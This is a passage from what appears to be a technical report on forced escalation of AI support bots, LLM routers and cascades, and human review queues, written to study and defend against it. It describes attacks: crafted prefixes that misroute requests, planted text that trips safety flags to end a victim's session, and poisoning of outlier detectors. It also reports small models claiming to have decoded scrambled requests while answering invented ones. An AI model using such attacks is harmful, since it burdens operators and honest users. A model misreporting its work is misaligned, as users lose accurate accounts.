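Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the blackout had exposed an "operational management failure", not an apparent software fault in the cars. In his view, Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. In a post quoted by Smart Cities Dive (2025), he called the failure "entirely foreseeable".

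Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it hadn't stopped at once because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. It also said that the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, The Voice of San Francisco reports. That explanation is a fair reason for finishing trips in progress but a weak one for accepting new trips after 5 pm. Waymo had also had a warning on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency in the city without an effective response, and the company acted only after a text from the mayor.

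While the facts were still unclear, law scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested another possible cause in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He writes that companies in this industry often have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests that exceed their capacity, and that this can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Some of the stopped Waymos were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrived could waste time on a car that was blocked by another car further down the list.

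### What Waymo has disclosed about its staff

At first Waymo wouldn't say how many cars had stopped or for how long, treating the figures as trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the total three weeks later, but the city still has no access to data on how long and where each car stopped.

In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the number of remote assistants on duty worldwide at about 70 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half of them work in the Philippines, and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. In its letter to Markey, Waymo gave the average time from request to answer as "a matter of seconds". The signal takes about 0.15 seconds each way from the American centers and 0.25 from abroad, so how long a car waits at an intersection depends much more on how many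 assistants are free than on how far away they are.

An average of a few seconds on a normal day is also a poor guide to a bad one. Suppose that 400 cars ask for help at the same moment and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds to answer. If all 70 assistants drop everything else, they need almost three minutes to answer them all, and many of the cars will exceed the two-minute mark. Fewer assistants would actually be available, since the other cities still need help and each assistant may handle only the kinds of request they have trained for.

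Markey's office asked seven companies how often their cars send requests to remote staff, and all of them refused to answer. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate how close the staff are to their limit. At the March hearing, Waymo also couldn't say how many people it had added to handle surges. A California law, AB 1777, does set a standard for the hotline, requiring that emergency workers be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds starting July 1, 2026.

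### The arithmetic of a queue

Staff don't have to be overloaded on average for long waits to develop. Call-center planners estimate waits with the Erlang C formula, which uses these quantities:

- **λ** is the average number of cases that arrive per hour.
- **μ** is the average number of cases that one employee can finish per hour.
- **n** is the number of employees.
- **A** = λ/μ is the number of employees whom the arriving work would keep busy all the time.

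The chance P that a new case has to wait is

P = [Aⁿ/n! × n/(n − A)] / [Σ Aᵏ/k! + Aⁿ/n! × n/(n − A)]

where the sum Σ runs over k from 0 to n − 1, and n! means 1 × 2 × … × n, with 0! equal to 1. The average wait W, in hours, is

W = P / (nμ − λ)

The denominator of W is the spare capacity, the number of additional cases per hour that the staff could handle. As spare capacity shrinks toward zero, the wait grows without limit. The formula applies only when λ is below nμ.

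Suppose the parcel company has 20 employees and a case takes six minutes on average. Then μ is 10 and the team can handle 200 cases an hour. On an ordinary day 170 arrive an hour, so A is 17. The table shows what forced escalations add.

| Forced cases per hour | Total per hour | Chance of waiting | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 39% | 0.8 minutes | 2 |
| 10 | 180 | 55% | 1.7 minutes | 5 |
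| 25 | 195 | 87% | 10.5 minutes | 34 |
| 40 | 210 | All, eventually | No limit | Grows by 10 an hour |

The last column is calculated from Little's law, under which the average number of people waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait. With 25 forced cases an hour, only about one case in eight is forced, but everyone waits roughly 14 times as long as before. One person with a script could probably reach that rate by starting a chat every two or three minutes.

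Forty forced cases an hour push arrivals above capacity. After an eight-hour shift, about 80 cases are waiting and a new customer waits 24 minutes. If the attack then stops and arrivals return to the normal 170 an hour, the same staff need another two hours and 40 minutes to clear the backlog.

When staff are close to full capacity, adding a few more shortens the wait considerably. With 22 employees instead of 20, the average wait at 195 cases an hour falls from 10.5 minutes to about 1.2. The company can therefore defeat this attack by paying two extra salaries per shift, while the attack costs the sender almost nothing. However, the company can't add staff at short notice. Also, 50 forced cases an hour would bring the total to 220, the full capacity of the larger team.

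The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that their lengths follow a particular random pattern (many short and a few long), and that nobody gives up. Real customers hang up, which shortens the queue but leaves them without help. The figures are also long-run averages, and a queue this close to capacity can take more than a day to reach them, so an hour-long attack would cause waits shorter than 10.5 minutes. Cars in a blackout don't arrive independently, because they all request help for the same reason at about the same time, so the backlog grows faster than the formula predicts.

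### Deferral that takes account of the queue

In these figures, the cost of escalating a case rises with the load on staff, whereas Chow's reject rule treats it as fixed. At 170 cases an hour, one more case per hour adds about 11 minutes to the combined waiting time of everyone in the queue. At 195, it adds about ten hours. A threshold that was right in the quiet period therefore escalates far too many cases in the busy one, even if the requests look the same.

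*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024; later renamed *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*) gives a rule that responds to this. Its example is a social network that uses AI to judge posts and sends some to human reviewers. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023. Platforms typically use two fixed thresholds. The AI removes a post if its estimated harm is above the upper one, keeps it if the estimate is below the lower one, and sends everything in between to a person.

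Lykouris and Weng identify two faults in this approach. The thresholds ignore the length of the review queue, so staff may get too many posts in a busy hour and sit idle in a quiet one. The posts closest to the borderline also aren't always the ones that most need human review. A type of post that is harmless on average may include a few very harmful examples, and reviewing that type can do more good than reviewing one whose posts are all mildly bad.

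Their algorithm is called BACID, for Balanced Admission Control for Idiosyncrasy and Delay. In its simplest version it already knows how harm is distributed within each type of post, though not how harmful a particular post is. For each new post it takes these steps:

1. It works out the expected loss per period from keeping the post and from removing it. The smaller of the two, r, is the loss that remains if the AI makes the better choice by itself.
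2. It multiplies r by ℓ, the number of periods for which the post will matter. The product rℓ is roughly what a human review could save.
3. It counts Q, the number of posts of the same type already waiting, as an estimate of the delay that another one would cause.
4. It sends the post to a reviewer if β × r × ℓ is greater than Q, where β is a weight that sets how much avoiding mistakes counts against avoiding delay.

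Suppose β is 2 and a post will matter for 50 hours. If the AI's best choice has an expected loss of 0.2 per hour, the left side is 20, and the post gets a review if fewer than 20 of its type are waiting. If the expected loss is 0.05, the post gets a review if fewer than five are waiting. The expected loss needed for a review therefore rises and falls with the length of the queue, and nobody has to adjust a threshold. When a reviewer becomes free, BACID picks a post from the type with the longest queue, after weighting each queue by how hard that type is to review.

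The guarantee concerns average regret, meaning how much worse the algorithm does per period than a benchmark that allows for the changing number of posts and reviewers. Let ℓmax be the longest time for which any post matters, and K the number of types. Leaving everything to the AI, or sending everything to people, can produce regret that grows in proportion to ℓmax. BACID's regret grows at most in proportion to

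√(K × ℓmax)

If posts matter for 100 times as long, the bound on BACID's regret grows only tenfold, while the regret of the two simple policies can grow a hundredfold. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no deterministic rule can avoid growth in proportion to √ℓmax, so in that respect BACID is as good as possible. A second version learns the distributions from the reviewers' decisions. It sends them some posts mainly to get labels, since it would otherwise never learn about the types of post it doesn't send.

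The guarantee holds when the number of posts changes over time, which covers many surges. It is less reassuring against someone who studies the system, because BACID assumes that each type has a fixed distribution of harm, and a sender who disguises harmless posts as a dangerous type changes that distribution. The rule for choosing the next post can make this worse. Reviewers turn first to the type with the longest queue, so a flood of disguised posts could take up their time until that queue shrinks. The admission rule limits how long the queue can get, which a fixed threshold doesn't. A rule based only on the queue wouldn't stop the attacks on learned deferral that Montreuil and colleagues tested, because those attacks target the choice of expert.

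### When chatbots write to public offices

A moderation system can decline to send a post to a person, but the law often requires a court or benefits office to process what people submit. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) studied what happens to such offices when AI makes submissions easy to write. They define agentic flooding as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents, since most can now use tools such as web search.

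In quantitative flooding, more requests arrive, for instance because a chatbot tells people about a benefit they hadn't heard of. This raises λ in the queue formula. In qualitative flooding, each request takes more work, for instance because a chatbot turns a one-page complaint into twenty pages of legal argument. This lowers μ. If the parcel company still received 170 cases an hour but each took 53 seconds longer, the average wait would rise to about 12 minutes, slightly worse than with 25 extra cases an hour.

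Schmitz and colleagues used LLMs to search 12 countries for examples and describe them, and people checked the results. They started with 2,288 candidate services and kept 84 cases from 11 countries. To qualify, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a government body or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI. Government officials made that attribution in 58 of the cases.

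Some German social courts attributed much of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. In Brazil, people tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. A few cases were organized campaigns, including mass challenges to voter registrations in the United States. Most involved people acting in good faith, so they aren't forced escalation, but they take up staff time in the same way.

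The evidence shows that officials in many places believe this is happening, but it is not good enough to measure the effect. Schmitz and colleagues do not say how much of any rise AI caused, and some of the rises began before ChatGPT appeared. In 87% of the cases, the cause was easily produced, legally sophisticated text. The selection of cases probably favors qualitative flooding, because a clerk can recognize a chatbot's style in a long letter but not in a form with ten short boxes.

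### Why a limit on requests only helps with volume

A rate limit counts requests, and a 4,000-page letter is one request. At a minute a page, reading it would take 67 hours. Schmitz and colleagues therefore expect rate limits to do little about qualitative flooding. A perfectly enforced limit might solve the problem in the eight of their 84 cases that involved only more requests, help in the 42 that involved both more requests and more complex ones, and do almost nothing in the 34 that involved only more complex requests.

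Enforcing one also requires knowing who is asking. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity checks for the most exposed services, so that one person can't submit under many names. Fees are quicker to introduce, but they keep out people who can't afford them, and in many places it is illegal to charge for welfare applications. Governments had added an obstacle of this kind in 14 of the cases. In 21, they had started using AI tools, usually for a single step such as sorting public comments. The damage so far has been moderate, and the responses governments have tried appear to work.

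### When load grows faster than staff

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, published in the same month, puts volume and complexity into one calculation and asks how long extra staff can keep up. Naito defines the load on reviewers as V × L, where V is the number of submissions per period and L is the time needed to review one properly. If V grows by a fraction v each year and L by a fraction q, the load grows by a fraction g, where

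1 + g = (1 + v)(1 + q)

Capacity grows in a straight line, by a fixed share b of its original level each year, because training reviewers takes time. Let s be the starting capacity divided by the starting load. The load catches up with capacity after t years, where

(1 + g)ᵗ = s(1 + bt)

If g is above zero and s is above 1, there is exactly one such time, because compound growth eventually overtakes any straight line. Naito acknowledges that the proof is elementary, and it is useful mainly for comparing remedies.

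If an office has 25% more capacity than it needs, s is 1.25. If submissions grow by 20% a year and each takes 10% longer to review than the year before, g is 32%. With no hiring, the load exceeds capacity after about ten months. Adding staff equal to 10% of the original number each year delays this to about 15 months. Freezing the number of submissions from the start, with no hiring, delays it to about 28 months but doesn't prevent it, because each submission still takes 10% longer to review every year.

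One-time improvements delay overload by less than one might expect. When load grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays the same, doubling the staff postpones overload by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the load postpones it by 11.4 years. Reducing the growth rate works better, since halving a moderate rate roughly doubles the remaining time.

The result depends on the load continuing to grow at a compound rate. Naito has in mind fields such as patents, lawsuits and peer review, where anyone may submit, a mistake can do serious harm, no mechanical check can settle whether a submission is right, and a person or organization is accountable for errors. Even there, growth may level off once most applicants use AI. In one of Naito's examples, Japanese patent applications rose to 82,188 in December 2025, 2.7 times the number in November, but this might be a single surge rather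 than a trend. Compound growth is less plausible for parcel complaints, since the number of parcels limits the number of honest complaints. The result also fails if capacity compounds at least as fast as the load, which might happen if AI could take over part of the review. Naito doubts this, arguing that an accountable person would still have to check the AI.

Naito proposes to charge for complexity as well as volume, using features that a computer can count, such as pages, claims and references. Patent offices already do a version of this, and applicants have adapted. After the European Patent Office raised the price of additional claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Naito's score combines several features to make such adaptation harder, though a language model that can shorten a text on request could probably learn to get around it. In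 a simulation with assumed growth rates, the whole design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with better staffing alone. Most simulated cases lost that advantage if the design's effect on load wore off within about six years.

The design also caps reviewers' hours, at 100 a week in one example, and unfinished cases carry over to the next week. This protects the quality of each review, but the backlog can still grow without limit if the office keeps accepting more than 100 hours of work a week. To limit the backlog, the office has to make some submitters wait before their cases join the queue. Naito would have them spend their own time rather than pay a fee, so that a rich company can't pay to flood the office. But the company could still hire people to wait, while a single parent with two jobs would have to find the time herself.

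## What the cases share, and how to treat nonsense and novel requests

In all six kinds of system, an automatic signal that takes little computation determines who gets something expensive or scarce, and outsiders can influence that signal. The systems differ in who benefits from this influence and who it harms.

| System | Signal manipulated | Who gains | Who pays | Is plain nonsense enough? | What limits the damage |
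|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service bots | Failed attempts, or the model's judgment | A customer who wants a person | The operator and others in the queue | Often, if the bot counts failures | Staff hours |
| Routers | Predicted difficulty | A sender who wants the strong model cheaply | The operator | Sometimes; crafted text is more reliable | The price gap between models, and spending limits |
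| Cascades | The weak model's confidence | The same kind of sender | The operator | Random text sometimes, blur hardly at all; a crafted frame nearly always | The strong model's price, and spending limits |
| Safety fallbacks | A danger flag | Someone probing the classifier or using up capacity | Users with harmless requests | Rarely; the text has to resemble a dangerous subject | A weaker model can still answer |
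| Planted text | A danger flag, or the time a guard takes | Whoever wants the session to stop | The session's user | Rarely; it takes a trigger | How many sessions read the text |
| Human staff | Requests for help, or their length | Protesters, or people with a claim to press | Everyone who is waiting | Unnecessary; many ordinary requests will do | Limits on how many cases may wait |

Nonsense works best where the system counts failures, because any three messages that the bot can't match will trigger escalation. A router or cascade uses a learned score instead, and random text can raise or lower that score, so a sender who wants a dependable result has to search for an input that works.

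The size of the loss also varies. At the prices used earlier, a forced request costs the writing app an extra $0.019 and a needless handoff costs the parcel company $2. To cause $100 of damage, an attacker would need about 5,300 forced requests to the app but only 50 handoffs at the parcel company. The app can also set a spending limit, while the parcel company's customers wait much longer once its staff are nearly at capacity.

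Planted text needs a different defense from the other attacks. In most of those, the sender of the strange input is responsible for it, so the operator can slow, charge or limit that sender. When the text is planted, the sender is the victim, and penalizing them would help the attacker.

### How far a detector can tell nonsense from novelty

The parcel company would like a detector that rejects random typing but lets through the executor's question about how to redirect a dead person's parcels. Most research addresses the simpler task of detecting any out-of-distribution input, a category that includes both messages.

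The simpler task has limits too. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) studies detectors that receive a stream of unlabeled inputs. The stream may come to look stranger because honest users have changed, or because someone is adding outliers that resemble the oddest ordinary inputs. Balachandran proved that these two streams can be identical, in which case no rule can treat them differently.

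Suppose the parcel company gets 1,000 messages a day and accepts false alarms on at most 10% of honest ones. An attacker sends 50 of the 1,000 and makes them look like the oddest tenth of honest messages. About 95 of the 950 honest messages look just as odd, so there are 145 odd messages. The company can't rule out that all 1,000 are honest, so it can flag only 100. If it picks them at random from the 145, it catches about 69% of the attacker's messages, and about 66 of its 100 flags fall on honest customers.

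In general, if α is the limit on false alarms and π is the attacker's share of messages, the most the company can be sure of catching in this worst case is

α / (π + α(1 − π))

If the attacker sends half of all messages, the ceiling falls to 18%. Outliers that look less like honest messages are easier to catch.

Thresholds also go out of date. Balachandran tested 96 combinations of models and data, covering images, text and documents. Detectors set to flag 10% of ordinary inputs flagged 19.4% on average, because the new inputs varied more than the training data.

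Some detectors try to keep up by adding the strangest recent inputs to a stored list of outliers. When real outliers were rare and arrived in bursts, ordinary inputs soon made up more than 90% of the list. Each wrong entry made similar ordinary inputs look stranger, which led to more wrong entries. In the simplest case, the wrong share settles at

a / (1 − b)

where a is the chance that a new entry is wrong when the list is clean, and b is how steeply that chance rises as the list fills with wrong entries. Balachandran measured a b of about 0.95. At that value, an a of only 0.045 produces a list that is 90% wrong.

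A company that retrains its nonsense filter on whatever the filter rejects could run into the same problem. Balachandran avoids it by comparing each candidate with a fixed set of ordinary examples, never with the list itself. This kept the wrong share at or below 11.1%, and the guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses the outliers.

Attackers can also alter individual inputs. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, made ordinary images look foreign to a detector and foreign images look ordinary by changing each color value by at most about 3% of its range. An attacker would use the first method to force an escalation and the second to get nonsense past a filter. A detector's score was how often it rated a random ordinary image as more ordinary than a random foreign one, so guessing would score 50%. One standard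 detector scored 26% under the first attack and 4% under the second.

Their defense scores 25 noisy copies of each image, takes the middle score and checks how much the scores vary, since they tend to vary less for ordinary images. With the defense, the same detector scored 85% on unaltered images and 57% and 54% under the two attacks. That is a large improvement, but 54% is barely better than guessing, and the company would have to run the detector 25 times per image. *HALO* (2025) illustrates with a small two-dimensional example that training the classifier itself to resist attacks isn't enough either.

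These detectors may fail because of what they measure. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs. A common method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images, scored 53.7%, because the training hadn't required the classifier to learn what separates a cat from a dog. They argue that larger models, groups of models and training on sample outliers don't fix this problem. Training a bot only to separate "track a parcel" from "report a loss" likewise doesn't require it to learn what makes the executor's question different.

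Theoretical results are more encouraging for plain nonsense. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that an algorithm can learn to detect foreign inputs from ordinary examples alone if the two groups are more than some fixed distance apart. If the groups merely don't overlap, detection can be impossible, because infinitely many possibilities fit any finite set of examples. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, had already proved several impossibility results and concluded that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere.

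Random typing probably lies far from ordinary messages in most systems. The executor's question probably lies close to ordinary messages, because it uses everyday words about parcels. A detector may therefore be good at detecting the crudest nonsense but bad at detecting unusual requests from honest people.

### How language models answer meaningless text

An LLM has learned from far more text than a support bot, so it has a better chance of finding meaning in a strange message. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested models on artificial languages that keep much of English but replace its nouns, verbs or function words with invented ones. It presents the results as evidence that models rely on meaning. A perplexity filter might well reject such text as gibberish.

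But models also answer text they can't read. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), small open models often wrote that they had decoded a scrambled request, then answered a harmless one they had made up, such as a request for a tomato sauce recipe. A company that checks only for fluent answers would count these as successes.

Nonsense is harder to catch when it's written in fluent sentences. Arena, a site that compares AI models, describes a test of 100 questions that combine real technical terms in ways that make no sense. Three models graded the answers and agreed about 80% of the time. The share of answers that clearly rejected the question ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, while the best OpenAI and Google models in the test scored 48%. Longer reasoning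 didn't reliably help, and it lowered scores for several model families.

Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2* criticizes the test for rewarding a flat refusal to engage, which is partly a matter of style. A model can notice that a question makes no sense and still try to be helpful. This objection matters less for a support system, where the model only has to notice the problem and a fixed rule can choose the reply.

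*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) similarly tested 20 models on questions that have no answer and found that training them to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining to answer. Models have changed quickly since then. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted nonsense at least half the time until late 2025. An operator should therefore test the exact model it plans to use.

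Answering nonsense costs money even if nothing escalates. In *LLM Chatbots Vulnerable to Simple Bot Manipulation*, Howell describes simple programs that sent Llama 3.1 8B, an older small model, random pieces of television scripts or randomly assembled questions. The model gave a different answer to each of 1,000 messages. It took between 50,000 and six million times as long to produce a message as the programs did. Only a program that kept asking the same question got short replies, and by the twentieth exchange the model was repeating a single word.

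### Who gets mistaken for a prankster

On the phone, a nonsense filter works only from the speech recognizer's transcript. The usual measure of a recognizer is its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

The highest error rates are for people with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech slurred or slow. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) cites earlier studies in which error rates often exceed 30% for moderate cases and 60% for severe ones. *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026) cites accuracy as low as 50–60% for children with cerebral palsy, up to 78% of whom have dysarthria. Stuttering also causes errors. *STEAMROLLER* (2026) lists five forms that each disrupt recognition differently, including blocks, drawn-out sounds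 and repeated words.

The gap is smaller for older adults with memory complaints, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites error rates of 23–34% for them and 15–34% for other older adults, depending on the task. It also lists studies that found lower accuracy for people with some first languages and from some regions and ethnic groups, including speakers of African American English.

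Second-language speakers hesitate more, which adds to the problem. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites findings that learners use fillers such as "um" more than twice as often as native speakers, and that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, gets only 56% of disfluent words right. But hesitation alone doesn't explain who gets misheard. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) compared thirteen speakers. The one who hesitated and repeated himself most had a roughly average number of recognition errors, while the speaker with the second most disfluencies had the most errors.

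None of these figures covers people in distress. A frightened customer may repeat herself, leave out the order number or type in fragments, and a filter could easily misclassify her messages as nonsense.

A request can still succeed when a word is wrong. In the noise experiment described earlier, Claude still understood most of the requests, and more than a simple classifier did. An LLM behind the recognizer may therefore help these callers more than a better nonsense filter would.

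A low average error rate can hide a high rate for a small group. Suppose a phone line gets 10,000 calls a day, including 50 from pranksters and 200 from honest callers whose speech the recognizer handles badly. The filter catches 45 of the prank calls. It also flags 20% of the 200, which is 40 calls, and 0.5% of the remaining 9,750, which is about 49, so about two thirds of the flagged calls are honest. The false-positive rate for all honest calls is only 0.9%, but it is 40 times as high for callers whose speech the recognizer handles badly as for other honest callers.

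### A reply for each kind of input

No detector can sort these inputs reliably, so the first reply should use few resources in case the sender is a prankster and do little harm in case the sender is honest. The parcel company could handle four kinds of message as follows.

**Nonsense gets a fixed reply that takes little compute.** When someone types a line of random letters, the bot sends a stored message saying that it couldn't read the input, that it can track a parcel or report a loss, and that a button below leads to a person. A second such line gets the same message. Neither counts toward an automatic handoff, and after several more the bot stops replying until the sender presses a button. On the phone, the message should offer keypad choices, because asking callers to repeat themselves won't help if speech recognition can't make out their words.

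No model writes this reply, so sending it a thousand times costs almost nothing. In *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*, Willison quotes an early version of the idea, which told GPT-3 to give one stock answer to any nonsense question. The prompt prevented made-up answers but saved less money, because the model still had to read every question.

**An ambiguous request gets a clarifying question.** A customer writes, "It went to the wrong one." The bot asks whether she means the wrong address or the wrong pickup point. She chooses the address, and the bot reports the error to the depot. If her answer had still been unclear, the bot would have passed the conversation to the LLM instead of asking again.

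**The bot answers an out-of-scope request by plainly stating its limits.** A customer asks whether she owes income tax on things she sells by post. The bot replies that it can help only with deliveries and suggests asking the tax authority. An employee of the parcel company couldn't answer the question either, so a handoff wouldn't help. The reply still includes the handoff button, in case the bot has misunderstood her.

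**A novel request with high stakes goes to a person.** A customer writes that the courier left her insulin in a locked office and that she will run out tonight. The bot has no category for this. It sends the case to an employee ahead of the ordinary queue, attaches the delivery record and tells her to seek medical help if she can't wait. The executor's question is also novel but less urgent, so the LLM can draft an answer from the company's rules, and an employee can check it the next day.

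An ordinary request disguised by odd text should get its ordinary answer. If "where is my parcel" arrives surrounded by such text, the cheap tier can still look up the parcel. Shafran and colleagues considered having an LLM rewrite every request to remove the odd text. They thought this would probably work but would add a model call to each request and might make the answers worse.

### Escalating on stakes instead of confusion

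The parcel company's earlier threshold assumed that every mistake costs $10. If the cost varies from case to case, the expected gain from a handoff is

(chance the bot is wrong − chance the person is wrong) × cost of a mistake

The company should hand a case to an employee when the expected gain, which is the reduction in the chance of a mistake multiplied by the mistake's cost, exceeds the cost of the handoff, here $2. For the insulin case, suppose the bot has a 40% chance of being wrong, an employee has a 10% chance, and a mistake costs $5,000. The gain is $1,500. If the question is about a depot's opening hours and a mistake costs only $5, the same chances give a gain of $1.50, so the bot should keep the case even though it is just as likely to be wrong.

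Anyone can falsely claim to need insulin, which is much easier than searching for a prefix that makes a router misdirect a request. The company can check some claims against facts the sender doesn't control, such as the contents or declared value of the parcel. But many real emergencies don't show up in a delivery record, so it would be safer to believe a serious claim the first time and check it afterwards, even though some liars will get through.

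The company might also train a classifier to find exceptional cases. In Doku's tests on film ratings, such a classifier ranked a random exceptional case above a random normal one 71% of the time on its training data, but about 62% of the time after the data shifted. Plain rules about health, money and deadlines will probably stay reliable for longer, although they won't catch dangers that nobody listed.

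### Budgets, charges and delays

An escalation budget limits how much staff time one sender can waste. If each account gets three handoffs a week, it can waste at most $6 of staff time a week, so an attacker would need 1,000 accounts to waste $6,000 a week.

Budgets are vulnerable to attackers who open many accounts, and they can also be unfair, because the customers whom the bot misunderstands most often will use theirs up first. The company can avoid much of this unfairness by deducting only for handoffs that an employee marks as needless, but a hurried employee may mistake a caller who is hard to understand for a prankster. Flags caused by outside text shouldn't count, because an attacker could plant text to use up someone else's budget.

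Charging puts the cost on the sender. The parcel company could take a $2 deposit for each handoff and return it if the case needed a person. But a customer whose parcel the company lost would then have to pay a deposit to complain, and some customers have no card. Charges suit services that already bill their users much better than they suit a public support line. Anthropic, for example, charges for some refusals.

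A delay costs no money, but it can hurt honest people more than attackers. A script can wait ten minutes between attempts, while a customer on a lunch break may have to give up. Still, a ten-minute wait after each needless handoff would limit an account to about six an hour. The delay seems reasonable if it starts only after several needless handoffs and never applies to urgent cases.

### Randomizing part of the decision

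Partly randomizing escalation makes it harder for an attacker to tell whether a change to the input affected the outcome, but it does little against someone who can keep trying. If a request below the threshold escalates half the time, five independent attempts have a 97% chance of at least one escalation, while an honest customer who asks once has a 50% chance.

The system could make one random choice per account each day and keep to it, so that repeating the request wouldn't help. The company would then give two people with the same problem different service for no reason it could explain to them. That may be acceptable when both models would probably answer correctly, but not for the customer waiting for insulin.

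### Keeping a direct route to a person

A button or key that reaches a person gives honest customers less reason to send nonsense. Some laws already require companies to honor a spoken request for a person, but a button or key works even when the speech recognizer fails.

Attackers can press the button too, but the parcel company can count the presses and limit how many cases one account has waiting. The button may also lead to more handoffs from ordinary customers who prefer a person. If it raised handoffs from 500 to 700 a day, it would cost the company an extra $400 a day.

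When the queue is full, the company could offer a callback to a confirmed phone number, which would make it harder for a script to fill the queue with false requests. Customers who can't use a phone would need a similar option by text or email.

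## How to test an escalation path for abuse

Budgets, fixed replies and handoff buttons can interfere with each other, so the parcel company has to test them together. A team of two or three people can do most of the testing on a staging copy, a duplicate of the system that real customers never reach. The team maps every route between tiers, writes down a limit for each, and tries to exceed those limits.

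### Routes, payers and caps

The map has a row for each way a request can move to another tier. At the parcel company it might look like this:

| Route | Trigger | Who pays | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot to LLM | Low confidence | The company, per token | $50 a day in model charges |
| Bot or LLM to employee | Repeated failure, or the LLM's judgment | The company, at $2 a case, and everyone in the queue | Three needless handoffs per account per week |
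| Button to employee | A press | The same | Three waiting cases per account |
| Employee to overnight ticket | Nobody on shift | The customer, who waits until morning | No urgent case waits overnight |
| LLM to weaker model | A safety flag | The customer, who gets a worse answer | One person's text never affects another's session |

The calibrated escalation rate can't serve as a cap, because it describes only ordinary customers. A cap has to hold whatever people send.

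The first draft of the map will probably leave out routes that nobody thinks of as escalation, such as an error handler that retries failed requests on the strong model. The team can find these by comparing the map with a week of logs.

The staging copy should have the same models, thresholds, rate limits and document search as the live system, but with fictional customers, a refund tool that moves no money, and a test queue in place of the real one. Document search is easy to leave out, but it can change the results a lot. In *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026), simulated fraudsters talked to AI agents at a fictional bank. Gemini 3.6 Flash handled 64.5% of the attacks safely when given the right policy documents, but only 51.0% when it had to find them itself.

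### Five measures

The team first has to decide what counts as an escalation. *SCOPE* (2026) counts a reply that transfers the user to a person, opens a ticket for one, or promises that a person will be in touch. A reply that only gives a phone number doesn't count.

Counting actual transfers to staff is safer than counting replies that offer or make one. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a trial, with about 2,700 users, of a new version of an assistant. The share of replies that routed a user to a person on request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, and the share that offered to do so fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. But the rate of actual transfers fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%. A team that looked only at replies might have thought the new version was saving a lot of staff time, or cutting off people who needed help.

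| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Forced-escalation rate above baseline | Share of abuse trials that escalate − share of ordinary trials that escalate |
| Cost amplification | Operator's added cost ÷ sender's cost |
| Missed-escalation rate | People who needed a higher tier and didn't reach it ÷ all people who needed one |
| Added waiting time | Honest customers' average wait during the attack − their average wait without it |
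| Time to recover | Time from the last forced request until the average wait is back to normal |

Cost amplification is the ratio of what the company spends to what the sender spends. It measures what MITRE, which maintains a public catalog of software weaknesses, calls asymmetric influence, in which an adversary makes a product use excessive resources without doing equivalent work. If the sender pays nothing, the ratio has no limit, so the team should report how many dollars an hour one laptop can cost the company.

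A defense can also burden honest customers. *Bankrupting DoS Attackers* (Chakraborty, Islam and colleagues, 2022) studies defenses that make every client use some resource, such as computing power, before it gets service. It bounds the total resources used by the server and its honest clients as a function of what the attacker uses. The parcel company could likewise include its customers' deposits and lost time when it measures the burden of an attack.

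The missed-escalation rate is the hardest to measure because a person has to judge who needed help. It equals one minus recall, so an agent with 90% recall misses one in ten of the people it should hand over.

### What to send

The team should try at least seven families of input and pair each abuse test with a legitimate request that the system could mistake for abuse but should answer well.

| Input family | What it reveals | Matching legitimate request |
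|---|---|---|
| Random characters | Whether failed attempts add up to a handoff | A badly mistyped report of a lost parcel |
| Mixed languages | Whether the bot confuses an unfamiliar mix with difficulty | A customer who switches between Spanish and English |
| Noise on a call or in a photo | Whether unreadable input loops, disconnects or reaches a person | A caller at a bus stop, or a dark photo of a damaged box |
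| Valid but rare requests, with an invented story | Whether the system checks a story against its records | An executor with a real parcel to redirect |
| Contradictory requests | Whether the bot asks a question or gives up | A customer who changes her mind halfway through |
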